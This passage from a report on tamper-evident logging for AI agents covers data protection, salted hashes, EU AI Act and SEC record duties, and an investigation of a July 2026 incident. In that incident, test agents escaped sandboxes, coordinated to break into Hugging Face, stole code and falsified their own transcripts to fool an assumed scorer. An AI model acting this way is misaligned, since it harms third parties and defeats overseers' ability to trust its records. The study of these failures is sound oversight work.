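Under its zero-retention terms, OpenAI never logs a business customer's prompts or the model's answers, so the preservation order did not affect these customers. On ordinary API terms, OpenAI removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days.

Zero retention removes a second record that an investigator could compare with the operator's. Suppose firm A's purchasing agent ran on these terms and firm B suspected that someone had edited the log. OpenAI would have no copy of what the model received or returned, so firm B could not use one to expose a forgery, nor could firm A use one to defend an unaltered log. OpenAI would also have no past sessions to search if it later found a fault in the model or suspected misuse.

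The terms bind only the vendor, though. Firm A can still keep a full log, and firm B and the bank have their own records of the order and payment. But under zero retention, the operator is the only source for the model's side of the session, and it can choose to keep nothing.

A signed receipt could restore some of what is lost. The vendor would hash each prompt and answer, sign the hash, return it to the customer, and keep nothing. Firm A could later show that its copy of the exchange matched what passed through the vendor's servers. Sello is a similar proposal, in which a service signs a receipt for each request an agent sends it. OpenAI's description of its zero-retention terms mentions no such receipt.

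### What European data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data in the EU. Three of its rules matter most for session records. Data minimisation means firm A may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Storage limitation means it must erase or anonymise the data once it has achieved that purpose and any retention period set by law has ended. The right to erasure lets a person ask for earlier deletion in some circumstances.

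These rules still allow firm A to keep a log. Settling disputes with suppliers is a legitimate reason to keep an approval, and the right to erasure has an exception for data that a company needs for legal claims. But the rules make it harder to justify keeping every prompt for years in case it proves useful. They also limit later uses, so firm A could not simply use approvals it had stored for disputes to rank managers.

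The *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) apply these rules to blockchains. The EU's national data protection authorities sit on the Board, so the guidelines are a good indication of how those authorities will read the law, though they do not bind the courts. The Board consulted on a first version from April 2025 and adopted the final one on 7 July 2026.

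The guidelines advise against storing personal data on a blockchain and state that technical impossibility is no excuse for breaking the GDPR. The guidelines also describe three ways to make data less revealing if a company needs to put it on the chain.

| What goes on the chain | What the company destroys to erase it | The Board's reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted data | The decryption key | It is still personal data, and the encryption will eventually become obsolete if the chain lasts indefinitely |
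| A hash made with a secret random value or key | The random value or key | It is still personal data, and the secret may have leaked or been poorly chosen |
| A perfectly hiding commitment | The original data and the secret needed to open the commitment | It becomes useless afterwards, provided that the scheme is state of the art |

The advice on hashes is not entirely consistent. One passage recommends using a keyed hash or a commitment to prove that data existed, while keeping the data elsewhere. A later passage advises against putting personal data on a chain in clear, encrypted or hashed form, because it is so difficult to erase. A cautious operator would probably read the first passage as describing the least bad option. The EDPB's report on the consultation (2026) says it did not adopt requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant.

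The guidelines also recommend permissioned blockchains, where an authority decides who may take part, and allow public ones only if the processing has a purpose that requires public access. This conflicts with the main argument for anchoring on Ethereum, that strangers can check the record without prior agreement. Firm A could answer that verification by strangers is its purpose, but it would have to document why a witness or a timestamp would not be enough.

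It could also argue that a Merkle root over many entries isn't personal data. The guidelines don't discuss Merkle roots. The argument is strongest once firm A has destroyed everything that could connect the root to a person. The Board is revising its test for anonymity. PPC Land (2026) reports that the draft, which was open for comment until 30 October, adds a criterion on inferring a person's identity.

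### Guessing the data behind a hash

Nobody knows a practical way to run SHA-256 backwards, but an attacker can run it forwards on every plausible input. A ten-digit phone number has 10¹⁰ possible values. At a billion hashes a second, which a good graphics card can exceed, trying them all takes:

10¹⁰ ÷ 10⁹ = 10 seconds

An attacker can hash each possible number until the result matches the stored hash, so the EDPB considers a bare hash generally insufficient for personal data on a public blockchain.

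An approval can be easier to guess than a phone number. Suppose entry 4 has a known format and contains only a manager's name, a yes or no, and the time to the second. If firm A has 50 managers and the attacker knows the day, there are 50 × 2 × 86,400, or 8.64 million, possible entries. The attacker can try them all in less than a hundredth of a second.

The remedy is to add a secret random value, called a salt, before hashing:

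c = H(r ‖ m)

Here m is the data and r is the salt. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. To test whether a particular phone number produced the hash, an attacker would have to try every salt, which would take about 10²² years at a billion a second. When firm A wants to prove what the entry contained, it discloses m and r, and firm B recomputes c.

The salt has to stay secret until the entry is opened. In password storage, by contrast, the salt is normally stored next to the hash and only forces an attacker to crack each password separately. Each entry also needs its own salt. If firm A used one salt for the whole log, opening entry 4 for firm B would reveal that salt, and firm B could start guessing the other entries.

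An anchored root is much harder to attack than a single hash, even without salts. To test a guess about entry 4 against the root of an eight-entry log, an outsider also needs the exact hashes of the other seven entries. If each of the eight had a million plausible versions, the outsider would have 10⁴⁸ combinations to test.

Proofs are riskier because they contain some of those hashes. The proof for entry 4 gives firm B the hash of entry 3, the spending-limit check. Firm B knows the price and probably the format. If the limit is a whole number of dollars up to a million and firm B knows the time to within ten minutes, it has 600 million possibilities to try. It could try them all in 0.6 seconds, find the limit and price its next offer just below it. A salt in entry 3 would prevent this.

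An anchor that covers only one event also lacks the protection of a larger batch. Brömme suggests immediate or individual anchoring for high-impact events such as approvals and data transfers. The most sensitive events could therefore appear as single hashes on a public ledger, where anyone could test guesses about their contents if the hashes were unsalted.

The payload hash in a Flight Recorder record has the same weakness, because Bindschaedler and colleagues compute it from the unencrypted payload and describe no salt. A verifier who has only the record could guess a short, predictable payload and check the guess against the hash, so their claim that such a verifier learns nothing about the event's content is too strong. Most payloads, though, have enough detail in their eight fields to make guessing difficult. The record also shows the tool name in clear text, and a name such as "terminate_employee"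 would reveal a good deal without any guessing.

### Erasing an entry without breaking the log

Deleting an entry from a simple hash chain creates a problem for the verifier, who can no longer recompute that entry's hash. The recorder can avoid this by chaining salted hashes of the entries instead of the entries themselves:

cₙ = H(rₙ ‖ eₙ), and hₙ = H(cₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

To erase entry 4, firm A deletes e₄ and r₄ but keeps c₄. Anyone can still compute every link of the chain, and the other seven entries remain verifiable. The EDPB describes a similar result on a blockchain, where a transaction can lose its meaning for the people involved but stay in place so that others can check the remaining transactions.

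Firm A may also have copies of entry 4 in backups or in write-once storage that it cannot delete from. It can make all of these copies unreadable at once through cryptographic erasure, which means encrypting the entry before making any copies and later destroying the key. This works only if no copy of the key survives.

In the Flight Recorder, deleting the key to one event does not erase the event, because the recorder can derive the key again from the epoch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the operator to destroy the epoch key or re-wrap it, which means encrypting it under a new key. But the recorder derives the epoch key from the master secret. To erase one event permanently, firm A would have to save the keys to everything it wanted to keep, encrypt them under a new key, and destroy the master secret. Using an independent random key for each event would make this much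 simpler, though firm A would have more keys to store. Firm A would also need to salt the payload hash, since someone could otherwise test guesses about the payload against the hash even after the key was gone.

The EDPB agrees that cryptographic erasure (deleting the key) makes encrypted data unintelligible, but only if the key had not already leaked, and only until someone breaks the algorithm. This is a serious objection to putting encrypted data on a permanent ledger. It is weaker for a payload in firm A's own storage, because firm A can destroy the key now and delete the encrypted copies as soon as its storage allows. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their method satisfies the GDPR. They say compliance depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the metadata can be linked to a person.

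The perfectly hiding commitments that the Board mentions avoid the problem of ageing encryption. A well-known example, the Pedersen commitment, has the form:

C = gᵐhʳ

Here m is the data encoded as a number, r is random, and g and h are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical group. For any C and any m, some r produces that C, so C does not reveal which m firm A used, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

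Perfect hiding weakens the commitment as evidence. Anyone who could calculate how g and h are related, as a large quantum computer could, would be able to open the same C as a different m. Firm A might then present a recorded refusal as an approval. No commitment scheme can both hide a value perfectly and make it impossible to open the commitment as a different value, so an operator has to choose whether privacy or evidence gets the stronger protection against future computers.

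### What the timing of anchors reveals

The Flight Recorder's anchors reveal both how busy firm A's agents are at a given moment and how active they have been over time. If an epoch is 100 events, anchors 20 minutes apart mean about five actions a minute, and epoch number 1,000 means about 100,000 recorded actions in total. From a year of anchors, a competitor could work out firm A's working hours, its busy season and the week it switched to a different system.

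Anchoring by risk reveals more. If firm A anchors ordinary events in hourly batches and large payments immediately, an extra anchor at 14:07 suggests that it has just made a large payment. Brömme's list of events for immediate anchoring includes signs of a security incident, so an attacker who saw an unusual run of anchors at night might infer that firm A had noticed the intrusion.

These times can also be personal data. The EDPB counts account addresses and other on-chain metadata as personal data if they can identify someone, and it applies retention limits to them. Firm A is a company, so its account may not identify anyone, but for a self-employed accountant with one agent, the anchors could publicly reveal that person's working hours.

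Anchoring at fixed times removes most of the leak and also makes late anchors easier to spot. On an hourly schedule, the epoch number counts hours, and the anchor times don't reveal anything about firm A's activity. The 8,760 anchors a year would cost about $90 at the lower of November's Ethereum prices. Firm A would have to give up immediate anchors, so an intruder could have up to an hour to rewrite recent entries. If firm A used OpenTimestamps instead, it wouldn't publish its account at all, but firm B would lose the protection against a second version of the log.

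### What a commitment can prove after deletion

Supporters of commitments can answer the privacy argument by saying that deleting a record need not destroy all the evidence. After firm A erases entry 4, the anchored root still proves that the log had a fourth entry by a certain date and that nobody has changed the other seven.

It can also authenticate a copy that someone else kept. If firm A gave firm B the approval and its salt with the order, firm B could prove that its copy was genuine long after firm A had deleted its own. But the manager's data would still exist in firm B's copy, so firm B would need its own justification for holding the data and a date for deleting it.

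If nobody kept a copy of entry 4, the committed hash can't show whether the entry recorded an approval or a refusal. The dispute over the chairs began after three weeks, so firm B would still have had the entry if the retention period were 90 days, but only the hash if it were 14.

Firm A could record each deletion in the log, with the date and the retention rule applied. This would help firm B distinguish a routine deletion from one that firm A made after the complaint arrived, but it would not recover the manager's decision.

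## The view that recording should be compulsory

Firm A decides what its agent's log contains and when to delete it, and anyone in a dispute with the firm has to rely on what is left. Firm B has its own copy of the order for the chairs, but many people would have much less evidence. Suppose firm A also uses an agent to rank job applicants, and the agent gives a qualified applicant a low score because it misreads the dates on her CV. She receives a two-line rejection. Firm A's log, if the firm keeps one, contains the text the agent read, the score, and the name of anyone who checked the score.

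The main argument for compulsory records is that firms expecting trouble have the most reason not to keep them. A log helps a firm if its agent behaved well and hurts it if the agent made an expensive mistake. Courts correct this only in part, because the US penalties under Rule 37(e) for losing evidence don't reach a firm that never kept a log.

Even a technically skilled victim can struggle to establish what an agent did. Kuan told Help Net Security that, by Hugging Face's account of the July intrusion, investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs and could not practically reconstruct its actions by hand.

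The idea of a compulsory recorder is older than today's agents. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield, a roboticist, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist, proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators would need this record to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it.

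Software agents are easier to record than robots in that their tool calls are already text. The process for investigating plane crashes is harder to copy. Aviation law requires flight recorders, and an independent investigator reads them after a crash, whereas an agent's log normally stays with the company whose agent is under suspicion.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes recording compulsory only for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If firm A bought its recruitment agent from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and firm A is the deployer.

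| Article | Who has the duty | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner in the gravest cases |

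*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. These purposes do not include settling a dispute with a rejected applicant, though the same entries might help her.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as one that picks out faces in a crowd. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. The provider of a recruitment agent has no such list and must work out which events are relevant.

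Articles 19 and 26(6) require logs to be kept for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise, and for longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Whoever controls the logs holds them. If the recruitment agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor probably has most of the log, and if it runs on firm A's machines, firm A does. Either way, the evidence stays with a company that may be at fault. Authorities can demand the provider's logs under Article 21. Article 86 may give the applicant a right to an explanation of the agent's role in the decision, but it doesn't give her the log.

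Serious incidents under Article 73 include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider has at most 15 days to report a serious incident, but only ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The deadline depends on when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company with poor logs may have longer to report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had carried out the attack.

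### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. It classifies an AI system by its use (Annex III) or by the regulated product it belongs to (Annex I).

| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Annex III covers recruitment |
| Assesses whether a person can repay a loan | Yes | Annex III covers creditworthiness, though not fraud detection |
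| Acts as a safety component of a medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes | Annex I covers medical devices |
| Orders office chairs | No | Annex III does not list ordinary purchasing |
| Writes software and changes a customer's database, as Replit's did | No | Annex III does not list general programming |
| Attacks computers in a developer's internal test, as OpenAI's did | No | Annex III does not list it, and the Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market |

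An agent that does only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications into folders, can fall outside the high-risk category, unless it profiles people. But a company that sets a general-purpose agent to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, with all of a provider's duties.

The logging duties would therefore not have applied to Replit's deletion or the attack on Hugging Face, two of the incidents people most often cite when calling for better logs. After the deletion, SaaStr demanded that companies log every AI action, which goes much further than the Act does.

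### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* identifies the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and reports that it entered into force on 27 July.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the copy of Article 12 at artificialintelligenceact.eu both confirm the dates that Zhao gives, 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the classification rules and Articles 12, 19 and 26. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it applies to providers of high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect until the classification rules apply.

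Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the cut-off for existing systems moved with the new dates. A vendor could therefore launch a recruitment agent in November 2027 and have no logging duty under the Act until it made such a change. Vendors often replace the model inside an agent, and it is not clear whether that alone would count as a significant design change.

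### Neither tamper evidence nor a blockchain

The Act does not require tamper-evident logs. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not mention hashes, signatures, outside witnesses or blockchains. An ordinary text file could satisfy Article 12 if the system automatically wrote the relevant events to it. A log that omitted those events would fail even if it were hash-chained and anchored.

Some sellers suggest that Article 12 requires more than it does. VeritasChain Standards Organization, for example, promotes a framework that requires hash chains, signatures and external anchoring, and says it addresses key requirements of the article. The framework may be a good way to protect a log, but most of what it adds is not in the article. The organization's press release also gives the old date of August 2026.

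The March version of Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* makes more specific mistakes. It claims that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, but that paragraph contains no such requirement. It attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12(1), though the rule is in Articles 19 and 26(6). It also treats the duty to record the period of each use as general, though it applies only to remote biometric identification. A company that relied on the draft might buy protection it did not legally need and still misunderstand its duties.

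The Act deters falsification indirectly, because a company that gives an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. But the authority first has to find out that the information is wrong, which is difficult if the company can rewrite its log without leaving a trace.

### ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart

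Two standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in all kinds of AI systems. EN 18229-1 builds on it and is the European standard for Article 12. Both are voluntary, but once the European Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that providers who follow it meet the legal requirements it covers.

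Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft, the last stage before publication, while the European standard, EN 18229-1, was at the earlier enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. CEN, the European standards body, plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*. If CEN keeps to that date, providers will have about six months to apply the standard before the first duties start.

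ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the earlier draft of the international standard, bases the choice of what to log on risk. The provider has to explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. The draft requires an organisation to identify its needs for integrity and confidentiality, but it lists checks for tampering only among the things that logging "can include". VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, adds that the draft provides for rules on who may read, write or delete logs and doesn't require companies to keep every log indefinitely.

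The European draft is stricter in some respects. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must make the logs last until someone can identify the harm and its source. For a biased recruitment agent, that could take much longer than six months. The draft also counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event, so a missing approval could count as one, which would have helped firm B. The draft has a clause on protecting logs too, so the final standard could require more than the Act does.

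### Rule 17a-4 and brokers' records

US financial regulation is a precedent for requiring protection against tampering. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep many of their records, including business messages, typically for three or six years. When the SEC allowed electronic storage in 1997, it required a format that nobody, including the broker, could rewrite or erase.

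The rule suited the optical disks of the 1990s but fitted later systems badly. A broker's live database changes all day, so many firms also paid for write-once storage, where they kept a second copy of their records only to satisfy the rule. Their staff worked in the live database, which did not have the same protection.

In October 2022 the SEC adopted an alternative to write-once storage, which brokers can still choose. A broker may now use a system that can change records, as long as it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every modification and deletion. The trail must show who made each change, where that applies, and allow the broker to recreate the original. The SEC wanted to make the rule less dependent on one technology and to let firms use their existing business systems.

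The amendment also lets brokers with electronic records name one of their own senior executives to guarantee the regulator's access. Previously, they had to appoint an outside party that could retrieve the records for the regulator. The change reduced the cost and security risk of giving an outsider access, but removed a small check on the broker.

An AI logging law could copy the SEC's 2022 approach by requiring that any change to a log leave a trace, and letting each operator choose the method. A hash chain with a witness would suit such a rule well. The SEC did not require a witness, so a dishonest broker that controlled its whole system might still be able to alter both a record and its audit trail. The SEC relies on inspections and penalties to deter this.

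Brokers' records have also had gaps that no storage rule could prevent. In September 2022 the SEC fined 16 Wall Street firms a total of more than $1.1 billion for failing to preserve business messages that their staff had exchanged on personal phones. The SEC could punish the firms only because keeping those messages was compulsory.

### Pressure from insurers and METR

Private rules could cover agents that the AI Act does not. The AIUC-1 standard may be an example, since Kuan says it requires tamper-evident logs. He also told Help Net Security that vendors adopt his recorder voluntarily because "it closes deals". He plans to offer a witness service, so he has an interest in describing the pressure to keep such logs as strong, and he concedes that his users so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying the tool out.

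An insurer that covers data deletions like the one at Replit needs to know whether the agent ignored a customer's instruction or the customer had approved the command. It could refuse to pay if there is no log, which might persuade a small software company to keep logs sooner than a regulator would. But the insurer's contract is with the operator, so even a policy that requires logs might not help an injured outsider to see them.

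METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wants developers to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that independent researchers would lead or at least review these investigations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The incidents included escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts by agents to hide what they had done.

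An incident log lists only failures, so it can be much shorter than a session record. But the company needs session records to find and explain those failures. METR wants investigators to have complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents ran, and also to have access to the models and be able to interview staff. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts.

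METR's proposal is a recommendation, but part of it overlaps with existing law. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. If an agent invented a test result but harmed nobody, this would probably not be a serious incident under the Act, though METR would want the developer to log it. Such cases can reveal a dangerous tendency before it causes harm.

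### Costs, empty logs and personal data

The most common objection to compulsory logging is that it burdens small firms. The ISO/IEC draft states that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. Storage is a minor part of the cost. A million log entries of 10,000 bytes each take up 10 gigabytes, which costs less than a dollar a month in ordinary cloud storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that even their full recorder added only microseconds to each event.

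Staff time costs much more, because someone has to assess the risks, choose the events, write the documentation, test the recorder after updates and answer requests from authorities. The AI Act does not exempt small companies from logging, but it lets them provide simpler technical documentation and caps their fines at a lower level. Most of the design work also falls on the provider, so a small firm that rents a recruitment agent would mainly have to keep the logs it controls. The objection is stronger against a rule like SaaStr's, which would apply to a two-person company with an agent that books meetings.

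Another risk is that companies will keep logs that satisfy the rule but reveal nothing useful. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work shared by people and AI systems, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody actually carried out. Firm A's log might show that a recruiter clicked "confirm" on 200 rejections, but not that she opened only three of the applications.

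Sharif's format also has this problem, because it stores inputs and outputs only as hashes. A hash could later confirm that the agent had read a particular CV, but if firm A had deleted its copy and the applicant no longer had hers, nobody could tell from the log how the agent had misread the dates.

Supporters of compulsory logging can reply that the law should specify more precisely what logs must contain. The Act already does so for biometric systems. A similar short list for recruitment or credit could require the version of the application that the agent read, the criteria, the score, and what the human reviewer saw and decided. A fixed list would become outdated, as the SEC's storage rule did, and according to the ISO/IEC draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. The European draft therefore also requires providers to keep reassessing which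 events they log. Combining a short compulsory list with this reassessment would probably work better than either alone.

The conflict with data minimisation is harder to resolve. The recruitment log contains the details of every applicant, including those who never complain. The Act requires the logs of biometric systems to identify the people who verified a match and to include the input data that produced it. Sharif's claim that the Act's record-keeping rules "do not require retention of personal data" is therefore wrong at least for these systems.

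The Act deals with the conflict partly by letting data protection law override the six-month minimum. That protects applicants' privacy, but it also lets a firm that would rather not keep evidence cite privacy as a reason to delete it. An authority could test that reason by checking what else the firm deletes. If the firm keeps applicants' CVs for two years to fill future vacancies but erases the agent's scores after a month, privacy is probably not its main reason for erasing them.

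## Whether the record is complete and true when it is written

A law can require firm A to keep its recruitment log for six months, but neither the law nor tamper evidence can ensure that the entries are true. The five views make different assumptions about how reliably software records events. If it does so reliably, the operator's own log needs little more than protection from later editing; otherwise, anchoring the log preserves its errors. The best evidence so far comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because outside investigators read the agents' records and described what was wrong with them.

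### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says it ran the agents with reduced safeguards, in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the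 break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

### What METR and Redwood had to work with

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board with over 70,000 messages and files. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model, so they depended on the data OpenAI gave them.

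On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates. If OpenAI had been less cooperative, the investigators would have had to write their report from less than a quarter of the final evidence.

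To estimate how much was still missing, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's actions, partly because the agent's working environment had reset and lost its recent history. Allowing for this, METR believes it had a bit over 90% of the activity. Agents also exchanged some messages and files through other services, which METR's copy of the board did not cover.

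The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them and checked its method against exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. The estimates were good enough to follow the attack from hour to hour, but would be weak evidence in a dispute over the order of two actions a few seconds apart.

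METR also had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted. It noticed no sign of redaction, but it had no earlier hash of the transcripts to check them against. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's published report, and it limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but it admits that, in negotiating the text, it considered whether a bad experience might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

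The agents also tried to falsify their own records, and over 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale false entries. METR describes all the false entries it found as obvious tests. It could not rule out subtler ones, because a successful enough falsification might leave no trace in the transcript.

The agents did this because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, although METR's understanding is that OpenAI's setup ran no such check. An agent that expects its log to affect its score has a reason to falsify the log, even if the operator keeps it only for audits. An operator that uses logs to score its agents should therefore have a second record that the agents can't influence.

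### Did the false entries reach OpenAI's logs?

METR's transcripts came from a recording system separate from the log files that agents could edit, and 96 of them contained clear evidence of false entries. This seems to disprove the claim in OpenAI's report that no observed attempt at manipulation "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

METR found no case up to 13 July in which an agent changed an entry already in its transcript. OpenAI's statement is consistent with this evidence if it meant only that kind of change, but the evidence counts strongly against the statement if it meant that the logs accurately showed what the agents did. Even then, the evidence does not quite prove the statement false, because OpenAI's graders and monitors may not have read the same records that METR received. METR guesses that a scorer would have used a transcript like the ones it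 received, but does not confirm this. OpenAI could settle the question by saying which logs it meant.

The disagreement is largely about integrity and capture authenticity, two of the properties described at the start. Nobody has shown that an agent changed an old transcript entry, but some entries were false when the system wrote them.

The message board's integrity is less certain. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the systems that held it, and OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages in any way that mattered, partly because they had little reason to, but METR had no transcripts from those last days.

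### What Hugging Face and outsiders recovered

Hugging Face had its own evidence, and on 27 July it published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). An extract in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reports about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover" from 9 to 13 July. The wording fits Kuan's claim that the company retrieved only some of the agent's logs, but doesn't indicate how many actions are missing.

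SC Media's *Dead drops in public* explains that Hugging Face combined its own logs of these actions with logs the agents had left on an outside machine they used as a base. The attackers' software therefore wrote part of the victim's evidence. There is no particular reason to think those logs are false, but an investigator should give more weight to actions that also appear in Hugging Face's own logs.

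Other people held evidence that neither company controlled. In the SC Media article, a security team reports that its monitoring service found two public repositories where the agents had stored material. The team listed 544 files and other objects and retrieved 510, with its own record of when each was uploaded. The material covers less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which a separate group published in September, uses public traces to describe previously unknown behaviour.

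OpenAI also identified its agents as the likely attackers by comparing records. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also seen the name of OpenAI's internal server and the same account at the outside service. Neither company needed a blockchain for this, because each already held details the other could recognise.

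Hugging Face had weaker evidence of the agents' motives. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the benchmark in Hugging Face's datasets. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so the two accounts overlap. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. Still, the case is a good argument for logging agents' reasoning, which Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out of their recorder. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning and often described their cheating openly in it.

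### The cost of reading the logs

In a large incident, reading the log can cost far more than protecting it. METR spent about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits on the analysis, or roughly $300 per transcript, though part of the total went on the message board. Anchoring 100,000 events on Ethereum would have cost about $10 at November's prices.

People could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, the transcripts would contain nearly a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them.

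METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers could check only part of it. One agent missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make deceptive behaviour look more innocent. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the reading. METR saw no sign that the model lied about the attacking agents' behaviour, but was not confident that it would have noticed such lies.

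Hugging Face also used AI to read its logs, and says this took hours instead of days. The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* reports that safety filters on commercial models first blocked the task because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM 5.2, an open model it ran on its own machines. METR had a similar problem until OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber filters. An auditor who expects to examine attack logs should arrange access to a suitable model beforehand.

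A tamper-evident log would not have stopped the attack if nobody read it in time. Some of the most useful records existed two weeks before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using an internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. OpenAI now says that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, but it is plausible because the agents reasoned so openly.

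### What a hash chain, witness or blockchain would have changed

The table shows what each of the three kinds of commitment would have done about each defect in the evidence. A witness and a blockchain share a column because they would have given the same protection here.

| Defect | Hash chain alone | Witness or blockchain | What would have helped more |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entries in the transcripts | No help | No help | A second recorder out of the agents' reach |
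| Activity lost in resets | No help if the end of the chain was lost | Would show how many committed entries were missing | Copying each entry to another machine at once |
| No times for individual actions | Would fix the order within one session | Would give a latest possible time for each batch | An ordinary time field in every entry |
| Transcripts selected by OpenAI | No help | Would reveal missing sessions if one numbered log covered them all | Direct access for the investigators |
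| Reliance on OpenAI's word about redaction | No help | Would show that committed entries were unchanged | Giving outsiders an encrypted copy at the time |
| Possible changes to the message board | No help | Would reveal changes made after a commitment | An early copy on a separate system |
| Messages sent through other services | No help | No help | Those services' own records |
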